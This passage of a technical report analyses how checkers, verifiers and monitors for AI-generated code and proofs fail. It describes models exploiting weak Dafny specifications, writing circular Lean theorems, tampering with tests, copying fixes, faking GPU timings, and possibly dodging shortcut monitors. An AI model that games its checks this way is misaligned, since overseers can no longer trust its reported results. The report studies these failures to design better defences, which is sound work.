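A soundness theorem covers the language defined in its proof, but the language used in practice may allow more. This gap affects both conservative rules and equivalence checkers. SafePyMC has to run untrusted Python before it can inspect the model, and Volta's proof treats numbers as exact, although graphics processors round them. Tests that run the real program on the real hardware don't have this gap.

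The gap is wider when the proof is about a separate program from the one being delivered. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues gave a model real issues from Python projects. For each issue, the model had to submit a patch, along with a separate program that captured the required behaviour and a proof for Nagini, a Python verifier. Hidden tests graded the patch. In the last evaluation of the main run, 87.2% of the 109 attempts had a complete proof, but only 72.5% had a patch that passed, so at least 16 attempts had a valid proof and a failing patch. Nothing suggests that the model was exploiting the difference, but a filter that checked only the proof would have accepted those attempts.

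One fix is to restrict the real language until it matches the one the proof covers, as SafeStan attempts to do. Another is to test the finished artifact even when a proof exists.

### Behaviour that the tests don't reach

Execution tests can miss errors on untried inputs, as with some of the contest shortcuts, and errors within the tolerance, as with the kernels that returned zeros. Bounded model checking can miss errors beyond its bound. A proof for all inputs and a conservative rule don't have this gap, because neither relies on a sample.

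More tests narrow the gap, but passing them is weaker evidence if the generator was trained on the test results. Passing 300 random tests rules out failure rates above 1%, with about 95% confidence, only if the tests were chosen independently of the program's faults. If the tests stay the same throughout training, any faults in the surviving programs are ones those tests miss. Drawing new inputs after the program is finished removes this problem, but some faulty programs will still pass if enough are tested. Of 1,000 faulty programs that each fail on 1% of inputs, about 49 would pass 300 fresh tests.

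### Specifications weaker than the intention

A weak specification can let a bad output past any kind of check. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train open models on Dafny tasks derived from a collection of coding problems. The reward for verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but inspection showed that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solutions. Tan calls this specification hacking.

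If the specification of a sorting routine requires only that the output be in ascending order, a routine that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and Dafny will confirm this. A specification can also expose the answer by defining it through a helper function that the program may call. The program can then return that function's result without implementing anything.

Tan then removed the underspecified and vulnerable tasks. On the rest, training with verifier feedback over several turns raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The tasks and the training method both changed, so the difference between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't measure how much of the earlier reward came from hacking. An easy precaution is to submit a few trivial programs before training, such as one that returns an empty list, and inspect every task on which one verifies.

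A generator can also weaken the specification if it can influence what it must prove. Ma and colleagues give a program partial credit for the share of proof obligations it meets. A proof obligation is one thing the verifier has to establish, such as a postcondition. They fix the number of obligations before the model starts, because if they counted those in the submitted program, the model could add the loop invariant `true`, which always holds, and get credit for proving it.

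They ran into a subtler form of the problem when they tried to reward useful intermediate steps. They took facts from a known proof, inserted them into the model's program, and used Dafny to check whether the model's annotations were enough to prove them. When they first inserted the facts as loop invariants, programs with only meaningless annotations passed most of these checks. A verifier may assume an invariant at the start of a loop pass when it checks that the invariant still holds at the end, so the inserted facts helped prove themselves. When inserted as separate assertions in the same programs, the facts passed only about a third as often.

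In Lean projects, AI agents often write the formal statements as well as the proofs. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng et al., 2026) describes a project in which agents formalised a hundred-page proof from quantum complexity theory in 126,367 lines of Lean. The main proof took 63 days. An early draft of the main theorem, from April 2026, included the theorem's own conclusion as an extra assumption, and its proof was a single line that returned that assumption.

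This draft contained no `sorry` of its own, and replaying it through the kernel would have found no error, because it was a valid proof that a claim implies itself. Maintainers of the project noticed the assumption, and a later version derived the conclusion properly.

Lu and colleagues call such changes statement drift, and they found that it distorted the most obvious measure of progress, the number of `sorry` placeholders remaining. On 29 April only one was left, yet 114 of the 283 target statements were not fully formalised. Agents had moved many of the missing steps into assumptions, which this count leaves out. When audits restored the intended statements, the count rose to ten before falling to zero on 23 May.

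The team added scanners for assumptions that repeat a theorem's conclusion and for names that suggest an unfinished step. The final name scanner, when run on old versions of the project, flagged 63 declarations on 6 May and none from 11 May onward, the date it joined the automatic checks. This scanner is a pattern ban on names, so the zero alone is weak evidence. Reviewers kept comparing the statements with the paper. At the end, an author of the original proof audited the top-level statements, and the team read the definitions beneath them. Comparing against a frozen statement can automate part of this work, but only after someone trustworthy has written that statement.

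### Checkers that the generator can alter

Any check, even a sound one, can be bypassed if the generator can change the checker, its settings or the files it reads. Gemini's edits to the contest test script did no harm because its programs were correct, but the same access would let a wrong program pass.

In the Lean project, the proofs, the automatic checks and the instructions for the AI reviewers were all in one repository, and agents could propose changes to any of them. Adding the axiom behind `sorry` to the approved list would let an unfinished proof pass the axiom audit. To protect the rules, Lu and colleagues' system loads the review instructions from a protected branch, so a change to them can't affect its own review. A separate repository also checks that the finished theorem matches an independently declared target.

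Ma and colleagues isolate the checker more completely in their experiment with real Python projects. The agent works without network access in a copy that contains neither the grading tests nor the later commits with the solution. The grader then applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the project, discarding changes to test files, test configuration, packaging and the scripts that run when Python starts. This rule could reject an honest fix that needs to change one of those files, but none of the benchmark's reference solutions changes any of them.

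### Selection without intent

An output can exploit any of these gaps without any intent to cheat. In another of the published episodes, a model had to annotate a method that collects the even numbers in an array. On the third turn, its reasoning correctly identified the missing invariant, but it submitted an essentially empty program, apparently by mistake. Dafny reported success because there was nothing left to prove. The audit detected that the specification was missing and scored the submission −0.6. On the next turn, the model restored the program, added the invariant and completed the proof. If the reward had depended on Dafny's verdict alone, the empty program would have received the full reward, and training would have made empty programs more likely.

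The pressure to exploit a gap is greatest on tasks where honest attempts fail. This experiment, like the coin one, used GRPO, which scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is from its group's average. Suppose seven honest attempts fail and get a reward of 0, while the eighth exploits a gap and gets 1. The exploit's score is (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about 2.6, and each honest attempt's is −0.38. If the seven honest attempts had succeeded too, all the rewards would be equal and the exploit would gain nothing. Impossible tasks are the worst case, because only an exploit can earn a reward.

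Selection doesn't require training either. The agents in the Lean project worked on a target until it compiled without placeholders or unapproved axioms, or until their budget ran out. Such a loop stops at the first version that passes, even if it passes because of a convenient assumption rather than a proof.

### Models that reason about the rule

In the episode with `assume`, the model read the rule and considered what it left out, so the result can't be explained as a slip. Ma and colleagues chose this episode as one of nine illustrations, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It comes from step 20, early in training, and the habit may predate training. The task also had no honest solution. Codex similarly hardcoded answers to the contest problems far more often when the tests were faulty. Removing impossible tasks may therefore prevent some of this behaviour, as well as being fairer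 to the model.

At the start of training on Dafny, 10% to 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. The largest model's failure rate then fell to nearly zero, most likely because altering the specification and assuming the result were no longer rewarded. But the rate includes only what the audit detects, so it would also fall if the model had found a way past the audit.

A developer could also read the model's reasoning and penalise plans like the one about `assume`. Ma and colleagues chose to audit only the submitted program, citing earlier research in which such penalties taught models to hide their reasoning.

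### Which hacks a language-model detector recognises

If a rule can't close a gap, another language model can look for outputs that exploit it. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this with TRACE, a set of 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, and three software engineers reviewed them. The agent games its task in one or more of 54 ways in 268 conversations and acts honestly in the other 249.

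The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one conversation at a time and 63% when it could compare several. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of warnings that are right with the share of hacks found. Tossing a coin would score about 50% on this mix when F1 is averaged over the hacked and honest classes. The detectors weren't guessing, though, as Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms when judging single conversations but missed most of the hacks. Detectors often cleared a hack because the user in the conversation had accepted the result.

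Deshpande and colleagues divide the hacks into "syntactic" and "semantic" ones, but they use these words differently than this report does for checks. Their syntactic hacks are mechanical, such as editing a test or targeting particular test cases. Their semantic hacks, such as leaking information or misusing a tool, are recognisable only from the context and the purpose of the task. Hardcoding a test's answer is a "syntactic" hack in their sense, although it gets past a semantic check, running the program.

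Language-model detectors scored 0.6 to 0.95 on the mechanical hacks and 0.0 to 0.4 on those that depend on context. The score measures whether a detector named the right kind of hack once it had noticed one, so it is only indirect evidence about which hacks go unnoticed. The human reviewers did well on both kinds. The models date from January 2026, and newer ones may do better. The result suggests that these detectors are most dependable on test tampering, which file permissions and a fresh copy of the tests can often prevent anyway, and weaker on the hacks that are hardest to write a fixed rule for.

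### Getting past a sound rule

A sound rule rejects every output that violates the property it guarantees, but an output can satisfy that property and still defeat the rule's purpose.

A checker can work correctly and still accept a useless output. The safe language for probabilistic programs accepts a model that has only memorised the next data point. Dafny verifies that an empty list is sorted, and Lean's kernel accepted a theorem that followed from an assumption identical to it.

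A sound rule leaves fewer ways for a bad output to get past the check. There are no equivalent constructs to exploit and no untested inputs. An output can still get through because of a difference between the proved language and the real one, a flaw in the specification, or access to the checker. Reviewers can then examine one specification instead of thousands of programs, though that can still be a lot of work. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the median specification was 16 lines long for textbook-style programs and 117 lines for programs based on real software projects.

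## What happens when the generator becomes more capable

A more capable generator writes more good outputs, but it may also find more ways past the checker. A short formula shows how the two effects combine. Let p be the share of outputs that are good, r the false rejection rate (the share of good outputs that the checker rejects) and f the false acceptance rate (the share of bad outputs that it accepts). Then

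good share among accepted outputs = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f)

If 20% of a generator's outputs are good, 1,000 outputs contain 200 good ones and 800 bad ones. A checker that rejects 10% of good outputs (r = 0.1) and accepts 5% of bad ones (f = 0.05) would accept 180 good outputs and 40 bad ones, so 82% of the accepted outputs would be good. If a stronger generator gets 60% right, the same checker would accept 540 good outputs and 20 bad ones, raising the share of good outputs among those accepted to 96%.

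Now suppose the stronger generator has also found an exploit that always passes, and uses it in 20% of its outputs. The checker accepts 540 good outputs, all 200 exploits and 10 of the 200 other bad ones. Only 72% of the accepted outputs are good, a smaller share than with the weak generator. If the exploit appeared in about 10.5% of outputs, the two shares would be equal, even though the stronger generator produces three times the share of good work.

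The good share depends much more on f than on r. With the weak generator, halving f raises it from 82% to 90%, while eliminating false rejections (r = 0) raises it only to 83%.

### Drawing samples until one passes

Generating outputs until the checker accepts one does not raise the share of accepted outputs that are good. Each attempt by the weak generator has an 18% chance of being good and accepted, a 4% chance of being bad and accepted, and a 78% chance of being rejected. These chances stay the same after a rejection, so the first accepted output has an 18/22, or 82%, chance of being good, however many attempts it takes. Allowing up to ten attempts instead of one raises the chance of getting an accepted output from 22% to 92%.

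Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this argument about language models that write code. They took programs that had passed the original tests for HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, and ran them on much larger test suites for the same problems. Even with unlimited attempts, some weaker models would have been less accurate than GPT-4o with a single attempt.

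Resampling can even lower the share of accepted outputs that are good when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the generator gets 90% of attempts right on half the tasks and 1% on the other half, with f = 0.05 and no false rejections. After one attempt per task, 94% of accepted outputs are good, because most of them come from the easy tasks. With unlimited attempts, every task gets an accepted output, but only 17% are good on the hard tasks, and the overall share falls to 58%. The share of all tasks with an accepted right answer rises from 46% to 58%, while the share with an accepted wrong answer rises from 3% to 42%.

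Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. When the harm was set high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

They also found that a larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs was wrong. The formula predicts this even if every model's incorrect programs pass the tests equally often, because weaker models write fewer correct ones. So the finding doesn't show whether the mistakes of stronger models are easier or harder to catch.

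### Resampling with a sound rule

A sound rule keeps f at zero for the property it guarantees, however capable the generator is. Resampling then works, because a false rejection only means another attempt. If the rule rejects half of all good outputs, the weak generator needs ten attempts on average and the strong one about three.

Stroebl and colleagues make the same point about proof checkers. They add that a checker could in principle reject every correct solution to a task, but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. It can happen with conservative rules. SafeStan rejects every honest version of some financial models, no matter how many a generator writes.

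If 30% of the outputs that have the guaranteed property are useless for the task, and the rule rejects useful and useless ones equally often, 30% of the accepted outputs are useless too. More sampling doesn't change that figure, and training on the rule's verdicts alone doesn't reward the generator for reducing it. A stronger generator may also be better at finding bugs in the checker's implementation.

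### Do false rejections shrink or grow?

A stronger generator might have fewer good outputs rejected, because it is better at rewriting them in a permitted form. The Stan translations support this, since minor rewriting by a language model more than doubled the share of published models that fit within SafeStan. Training on accepted programs likewise left fewer TypeScript runs stuck on the type constraints.

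But a stronger generator may also attempt work that can't be expressed under the rule. For example, a better statistician would more often use some of the Stan models that the rule still excludes, such as hidden Markov models. Strict rules can also make capable models perform worse on ordinary tasks, as the type constraints did for the best model in the TypeScript comparison.

Indirect evidence suggests that the effect of a more capable generator depends on the task. Such a generator is more likely to find a form of the program that the rule permits, but if no such form exists, the rule will still reject its programs, even though they are better. A direct test would give several generations of a model the same tasks and measure how many of their good programs the rule rejects.

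Even if r stays fixed, the share of good outputs among the rejections rises as the generator improves. With r = 0.1 and f = 0.05, good outputs make up 2.6% of the rejections when p is 0.2, 14% when p is 0.6, and 67% when p is 0.95. Someone who reviews the rejections of a very strong generator will therefore mostly find faults in the checker.

The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, found a related pattern in tasks built from real software issues. Unclear instructions or mismatched tests were much more common among the tasks that one of its models never solved than among those it usually solved. The team built an agent that reads each task's instructions, code and tests to find such faults. On tasks that people had labelled, the version that also saw the reference solution approved 87% of those whose tests matched the instructions, and 76% of the tasks it approved had matching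 tests. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

### A controlled test of leaky rewards

The formula treats f as fixed, but training on a checker's verdicts could raise f. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether ordinary weak tests have this effect. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps of GRPO. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang ran each version with five random seeds and fixed the main predictions and analysis method before training began.

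The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. But on 292 held-out problems, the model trained on them scored only 0.2 points below the other model, with a 90% interval from 0.4 points ahead to 0.7 points behind. Both models improved on the untrained model by roughly two to three points, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the small gap.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test set. About 48% were wrong (uncertainty range 36–61%). Others failed because the larger test set rejected correct code, used inputs that the problem didn't allow, or imposed a time limit that the program exceeded. The larger test set therefore has false rejections too, and counting every failure as a bug would have roughly doubled the bug count.

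The share of rewards that went to false acceptances did not grow during training. One reason is that GRPO favours the wrong programs as a class only when every accepted program in a group is wrong, which happened in 12–14% of the groups that had any accepted program. Also, on nine of the 11 problems where false acceptances were most persistent, the same wrong outputs were at least as common among the untrained models' accepted programs as among the trained models'.

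By contrast, the model that Egashira and colleagues rewarded for using the word "python" ended up giving almost no correct answers. That trick worked on many tasks, while each mistake here depended on gaps in one problem's tests. This probably explains much of the difference in results, since a generator gains more from learning a trick it can reuse.

Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and then trained fresh copies of both for 800 steps. None of the 12 longer runs showed the growth that the preregistered test was designed to detect. For one of the models, though, the test would have missed a four-percentage-point rise about 63% of the time. The experiments also covered only small models and short problems, so they don't show that larger models would ignore the same gaps.

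Zhang could predict the gaps by drawing 16 programs per problem from the model before training and counting how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. On problems with at least one such program, 46% of the rewards during training went to programs that failed the larger set, compared with 2% on the other problems. About half of the false acceptances came from 18 of the 250 problems.

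### Coding agents that look up the answer

An agent that can search a whole software project has more ways to pass tests than a model writing a short function. The Qwen Team trained such an agent, Qwen-Turbo, to fix real GitHub issues and rewarded it for passing each project's tests. The team had already removed later commits from the project histories and turned off network access for tasks that didn't need it.

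A review of the agent's actions found many shortcuts, but most of the attempts that used them were of kinds that passed less often than the overall rate of 60%. The agent tampered with the test software in 8% of attempts, and 41% of these passed. It overfitted to the visible tests in 30% of attempts, and 52% of these passed. It retrieved an existing solution in only 4% of attempts, but 72% of these passed.

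No check of the finished code can reliably detect this last shortcut, because a copied fix can be identical to one the agent worked out itself. The copied fix may also be good, so a user who wants the bug gone may not mind. A developer training the agent to debug does mind, because rewarding copied fixes trains the agent to search for answers instead.

The team therefore added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, including its commands, network access and edits. The monitor compares the record with a list of suspicious patterns and reduces the reward when it finds a match. After each stretch of training, another agent reviews recent attempts and adds any new shortcuts to the list. The table shows the share of tasks the agent passed, with and without a flagged shortcut.

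| Benchmark | Clean passes, no monitor | Clean passes, monitor | Flagged passes, no monitor | Flagged passes, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% | 65.0% | 41.4% | 0.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% | 66.3% | 23.8% | 0.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% | 50.3% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| Average | 40.2% | 60.5% | 28.6% | 0.6% |

The average pass rate, counting both clean and flagged passes, was 69% without the monitor and 61% with it. Judged by test results alone, the unmonitored agent looked better. During its training, the pass rate stayed high while the share of clean passes fell sharply towards the end, so the same tests became a less reliable measure of the agent's work.

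The monitor checks behaviour against a list of banned patterns, and it was used both to penalise the agent and to measure its use of shortcuts. Any shortcut missing from the list counts as clean, so the near-zero rates may partly reflect an agent that learned to use unlisted shortcuts. The clean figures without the monitor may also understate the agent's ability, since it could have solved some of the flagged tasks without shortcuts.

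The same work also compares judges for web pages. When language-model judges scored the source code and screenshots, the generator learned to write longer and longer code to raise those scores. A judge that also used software to click through the page in a browser led to higher test scores, and code length stayed stable.

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward can remain effective as models improve, and that developers must keep updating the checker along with the generator. Its experiments support this for test suites, judges and lists of shortcuts. A sound rule keeps guaranteeing its property without updates, although developers may need to add new properties as they find outputs that satisfy the old ones and still fail the task.

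### Where exploitation rose and where it fell

Exploitation increases with training in some experiments but not in others. It rose in the unmonitored coding agent, and Zhang cites a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which models increasingly exploited their scoring rubrics during training. It stayed flat or declined slightly in Zhang's own runs. In the Dafny experiments by Ma and colleagues, the largest model rarely failed audits once exploits no longer earned a reward.

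Exploitation plausibly grows when a reusable trick goes unpenalised and shrinks when the checker detects the trick. Task length may also matter. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the gap between passing the checks and doing the work widened by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. These studies follow models during training or across tasks, so they don't establish whether each new release of a model family exploits the checker more or less than the one before.

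Stronger models might also make mistakes that are harder to spot, which would raise f without any exploitation. Zhang cites a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues that found this in mathematics, factual knowledge and language reasoning. A side experiment by Zhang suggests the same for code. Two large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, read programs that had passed the weak MBPP tests and rated how likely each was to be correct. The scores below are the chance that a judge rates a correct program above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5.

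| Judge | Programs by the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Programs by the judge itself |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The judges did no better on each other's programs, with scores from 0.59 to 0.64. This suggests that the difficulty lay in the programs rather than in a model's failure to see its own mistakes. But the programs in the two columns come from different samples, and much of the judges' success may have come from detecting which problems had weak tests. Zhang presents the result as a reason for further research, not as a general finding.

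A higher f does not necessarily make the accepted outputs worse. In the opening example, the accepted outputs of the generator that gets 60% right remain better than those of the weaker one until f reaches 0.30, six times its original value.

### Proofs written by the generator

A stronger generator can also make checking more reliable by supplying a proof with its program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software for bugs by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to the library.

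EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. There are far too many possible inputs to test one by one, as their number has more than 150 million digits. Some libraries did not have this property at first, and Claude had to fix bugs in them before it could prove it. Anthropic says some of these bugs had gone undetected for years.

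*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports proofs totaling 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. A proof checker checks them, but people still have to read the definitions of the property, the entry points and the machine.

For comparison, Anthropic cites the 20 person-years that experts spent verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, while the new proofs show only that the test programs don't crash. A decompression library could pass even if it always returned the wrong file. The comparison therefore shows that some proofs now take far less effort, but not how much the effort of verifying a program like seL4 has fallen.

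The guarantee also applies only to single-threaded test programs, so it does not cover library code that the entry points never reach or errors that appear only when threads interact. It assumes a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, whereas most servers and desktops use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof that frontier models produced with expert guidance. It covers the entire run of an x86 program under Linux. Both projects work on the compiled code, so the compiler does not need to be trusted.

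A fixed syntax rule rejects the same forms whoever writes them. A filter that requires a proof rejects a good program when the generator can't find the proof, so its false rejection rate should fall as generators improve, while f stays at zero for the proved property.

The remaining work is to state the right property. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models of the software. Its example is a developer at Anthropic who had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software kit into Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that a proof about a translation doesn't establish that the original code is correct. Their employer sells verification services, so it has an interest in the argument, but the faults that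 Ammanamanchi and colleagues found in Lean benchmarks support it.

A longer proof does not always need a longer specification. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days, using 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem's statement fits on one line and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can check it without reading the proof. "This program never crashes" is almost as short once someone has modelled the machine. A full specification of a payroll system is much longer, and a better prover doesn't shorten it.

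## Which check to run first, and on what

A filter can save time by running a cheap check on every candidate and a costly one only on those that pass. If the cheap check takes time c₁, the costly one takes c₂, and a share a of candidates passes the cheap check, the expected time per candidate is

c₁ + a·c₂

In timings by Xin and colleagues, the Lean checker AXLE took about 9 seconds on average, and Comparator, which also replays the proof, took about 151. AXLE accepted about 6% of the requests. Running it first and sending only the accepted candidates to Comparator would therefore take about 9 + 0.06 × 151, or 18 seconds per candidate, instead of 151. The median times were lower, at 0.97 and 95.7 seconds, because slow proofs raise the means.

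The sequence would also avoid almost all of Comparator's timeouts. AXLE accepted 58 of the requests that Comparator decided and 58 of the 999 that SafeVerify decided, so it accepted at most one of the 62 requests on which Comparator timed out.

Running AXLE first saves less time as the generator improves, because more candidates pass it and go on to Comparator. If 90% passed AXLE, running the two checks in sequence would take 87 seconds based on the median times, only slightly less than running Comparator on everything.

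The cheaper check shouldn't always go first. If a candidate must pass both, starting with check 1 saves time when c₁ + a₁c₂ < c₂ + a₂c₁, which rearranges to

c₁ / (1 − a₁) < c₂ / (1 − a₂)

The check that takes the least time per rejection should go first. Suppose a style checker takes 1 second and rejects 10% of programs, while a test suite takes 3 seconds and rejects 60%. The style checker takes 10 seconds per rejection and the tests take 5, so the tests should go first. This order takes an average of 3.4 seconds per program, compared with 3.7 for the reverse. A check that only reads the program's text may still need to go first for safety, because it can stop a dangerous program before the tests run it.

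### How errors combine

When two checks run in sequence, anything the first wrongly rejects stays rejected. If a text scan rejects 5% of good proofs, even a perfect proof checker run after it can't recover them. The second, slower check then adds any false rejections of its own.

Adding a second check reduces false acceptances, but only if the two checks fail independently. Two checks that each accept 10% of bad outputs let 1% through if their errors are unrelated, and 10% if they miss the same outputs. When a kernel just calls a library, comparing its outputs at a second tolerance adds almost nothing, because they are correct at any tolerance. In the audit by Li and colleagues, all six validators accepted the disputed kernel that used NVIDIA's library for its matrix multiplications. Training can increase the overlap because it rewards bad outputs that pass both checks.

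If the fast check is sound, a filter can instead accept whatever passes it and send only the rejections to the slow check, at an expected time of c₁ + (1 − a)·c₂. Sun's eBPF patch works much like this, calling its solver only when the ordinary verifier gets stuck. This recovers valid outputs that the fast check wrongly rejects, but the outputs accepted by the slow check are only as trustworthy as that check. For example, if a numerical test of total mass checked the programs SafeStan rejects, training could favour programs that break SafeStan's rules but stay within the test's tolerance.

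### SOL-ExecBench

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) describe a layered filter for NVIDIA's benchmark of 235 GPU-kernel problems. They ran an AI agent on the problems and added defences against the tricks it found. A language model reads the source of every submission before it runs. During the run, the test software counts threads, waits for hidden work to finish, and checks that nobody has replaced the timing functions. It also moves the inputs to a new memory address before each timed run, so that a kernel can't use the address to look up a stored answer.

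The filter rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total:

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating at lower precision than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hiding work in a queue that the timer does not measure | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning stored outputs | 67 | 1.6% |
| Others, such as work in background threads | 29 | 0.7% |

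The layers catch different kinds of exploits. Some submissions contained compiled machine code disguised as text, which is hard to interpret by reading the source. One kernel filled in the right answer while the software was first recording its steps, then did no work during the timed replays. Lin and colleagues don't report how many exploits each layer caught or how many bad kernels got past every layer, so the 14.5% is not an error rate.

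The filter also rejects some legitimate programs. It bans the use of several work queues at once, because hidden work is difficult to distinguish from legitimate parallel work. Lin and colleagues accept this because they expect large language-model kernels to gain little from extra queues.

Another check takes almost no extra time. The benchmark includes an estimate of the shortest time the hardware would need for each calculation, and a kernel that appears to run faster triggers an inspection. Rejecting it automatically would be too strict, because the estimate ignores the data's values and the kernel may use a legitimate shortcut that depends on them.

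People review only the kernels that might become the benchmark's new baseline. It makes sense to use the slowest check there, because selecting the highest scores also tends to select exploits, as in the coin experiment by Karwowski and colleagues.

### Is the kernel actually called?

In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) ran a structural check before using a language-model judge. They trained GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a language for GPU programming, and found that it earned rewards without writing useful kernels. Some programs defined a kernel but never called it, while others called a kernel that only copied its input or added zero.

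The reachability analysis parses the program and lists its kernels. Starting from the program's entry point, it collects every name the code mentions, looks inside the functions and classes with those names, and repeats until it finds nothing new. If none of the kernels is among the collected names, the reward is zero.

The syntactic check catches a forgotten kernel, but not one that does nothing useful or whose result the program discards. It can also accept a kernel in a branch that never runs, because it follows names without working out which branches execute. GPT-5 therefore judges the programs that pass, using a list of known tricks and a category for unknown ones. Running the syntactic check first makes sense because parsing a file takes far less computing than a call to GPT-5.

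The model wrote a correct kernel on its first attempt for 77.0% of problems, up from 43.7%. Tehrani and colleagues report no catch rates for either check, so it is unknown how much each contributed. The judge and the generator also come from the same base model, so the judge may miss the kinds of errors the generator tends to make.

Storing verdicts and reusing them for programs that differed only in comments or formatting also saved time. Over three weeks, about 16% of requests matched a stored verdict, which avoided 227.6 hours of evaluation. Reuse repeats any mistake in the original verdict but doesn't add a new kind of error.

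### Training on cheap rewards

A lightweight check can also replace the compute-heavy one as a training reward. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards on two diffusion language models, which write a program by repeatedly refining a masked draft. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval, MBPP and the harder LiveCodeBench. A problem counts as solved only if all three sampled programs pass its tests.

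| Reward | What it measures | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Whether the answer contains code | 65.2 / 57.7 / 14.0 | 68.3 / 60.9 / 8.1 |
| Syntax | Whether the code parses | 52.0 / 58.3 / 7.3 | 67.5 / 61.9 / 7.7 |
| Static | Score from Pylint, a tool that looks for likely errors and poor style | 67.1 / 61.7 / 15.5 | 70.9 / 61.8 / 4.0 |
| Similarity | Resemblance to a reference solution | 65.7 / 60.2 / 13.8 | 70.3 / 62.5 / 7.5 |
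| Execution | Share of tests passed | 53.9 / 60.8 / 14.9 | 69.1 / 61.9 / 3.6 |

The static reward was best on all three sets for DiffuCoder but only on HumanEval for Dream-Coder. All runs used the same random seed, so small gaps such as 15.5 against 14.9 mean little.

Rewarding a model for code style can make it better at programming than rewarding it for passing tests. This is probably because when every attempt at a hard problem fails its tests, all the rewards are zero and the model has nothing to learn from. Pylint scores still differ between those attempts. A Pylint score can't replace tests in a filter, though, because a tidy program that solves the wrong problem can still score well.

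Mixing rewards had inconsistent effects. Adding the format reward to the execution reward lowered DiffuCoder's score on LiveCodeBench from 14.9% to 8.9% but raised Dream-Coder's from 3.6% to 8.7%. During training, the easy rewards rose quickly while the test results barely improved, so a higher total reward was poor evidence of better programs.

For DiffuCoder, generating and scoring an attempt took 29.3 seconds with tests and 26.5 with static checking, a modest saving. Mixtures that included execution took 29.5 to 30.3 seconds. Ouyang and colleagues rate format, syntax and similarity checks as taking little time but give no measurements for them. Most of the 29.3 seconds presumably went on generation, so even an instant check would have saved little. The choice of which check to run first matters much more with a checker as slow as Comparator.

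### Attacking the verifier before using it

No order of checks works if an output can change its own result. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, treat the graded code as potentially hostile. In their benchmark, an agent builds up each of 69 software projects over 5 to 15 steps. After each step, the verifier copies the agent's source code into a separate container and rebuilds the program there. The program runs under an account that can't read the expected answers or write to the reward file, and the verifier stops all the agent's processes before it calculates the score.

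During development, the researchers attacked their own verifiers. In one attack, a background process overwrote the reward file and the step passed. In another, a program read the expected outputs from disk and passed 62 of 133 tests. In a third, a program stored the results of an encryption function and appeared to run 194 times as fast as the original, compared with 38 times for the legitimate reference solution.

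After each successful attack, the researchers wrote a new check and tested it on both the attack and the reference solutions. Testing on the reference solutions guards against false rejections, but one honest solution per step is too few to show how often a check rejects other honest solutions.

The benchmark also has data on a check that takes even less work, which is to ask the agent whether it has finished. Agents reported completion without naming any problem in 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of those they failed. A filter that accepted only such reports would reject 27% of good steps and accept 52% of bad ones.

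### Penalty, zero or exclusion

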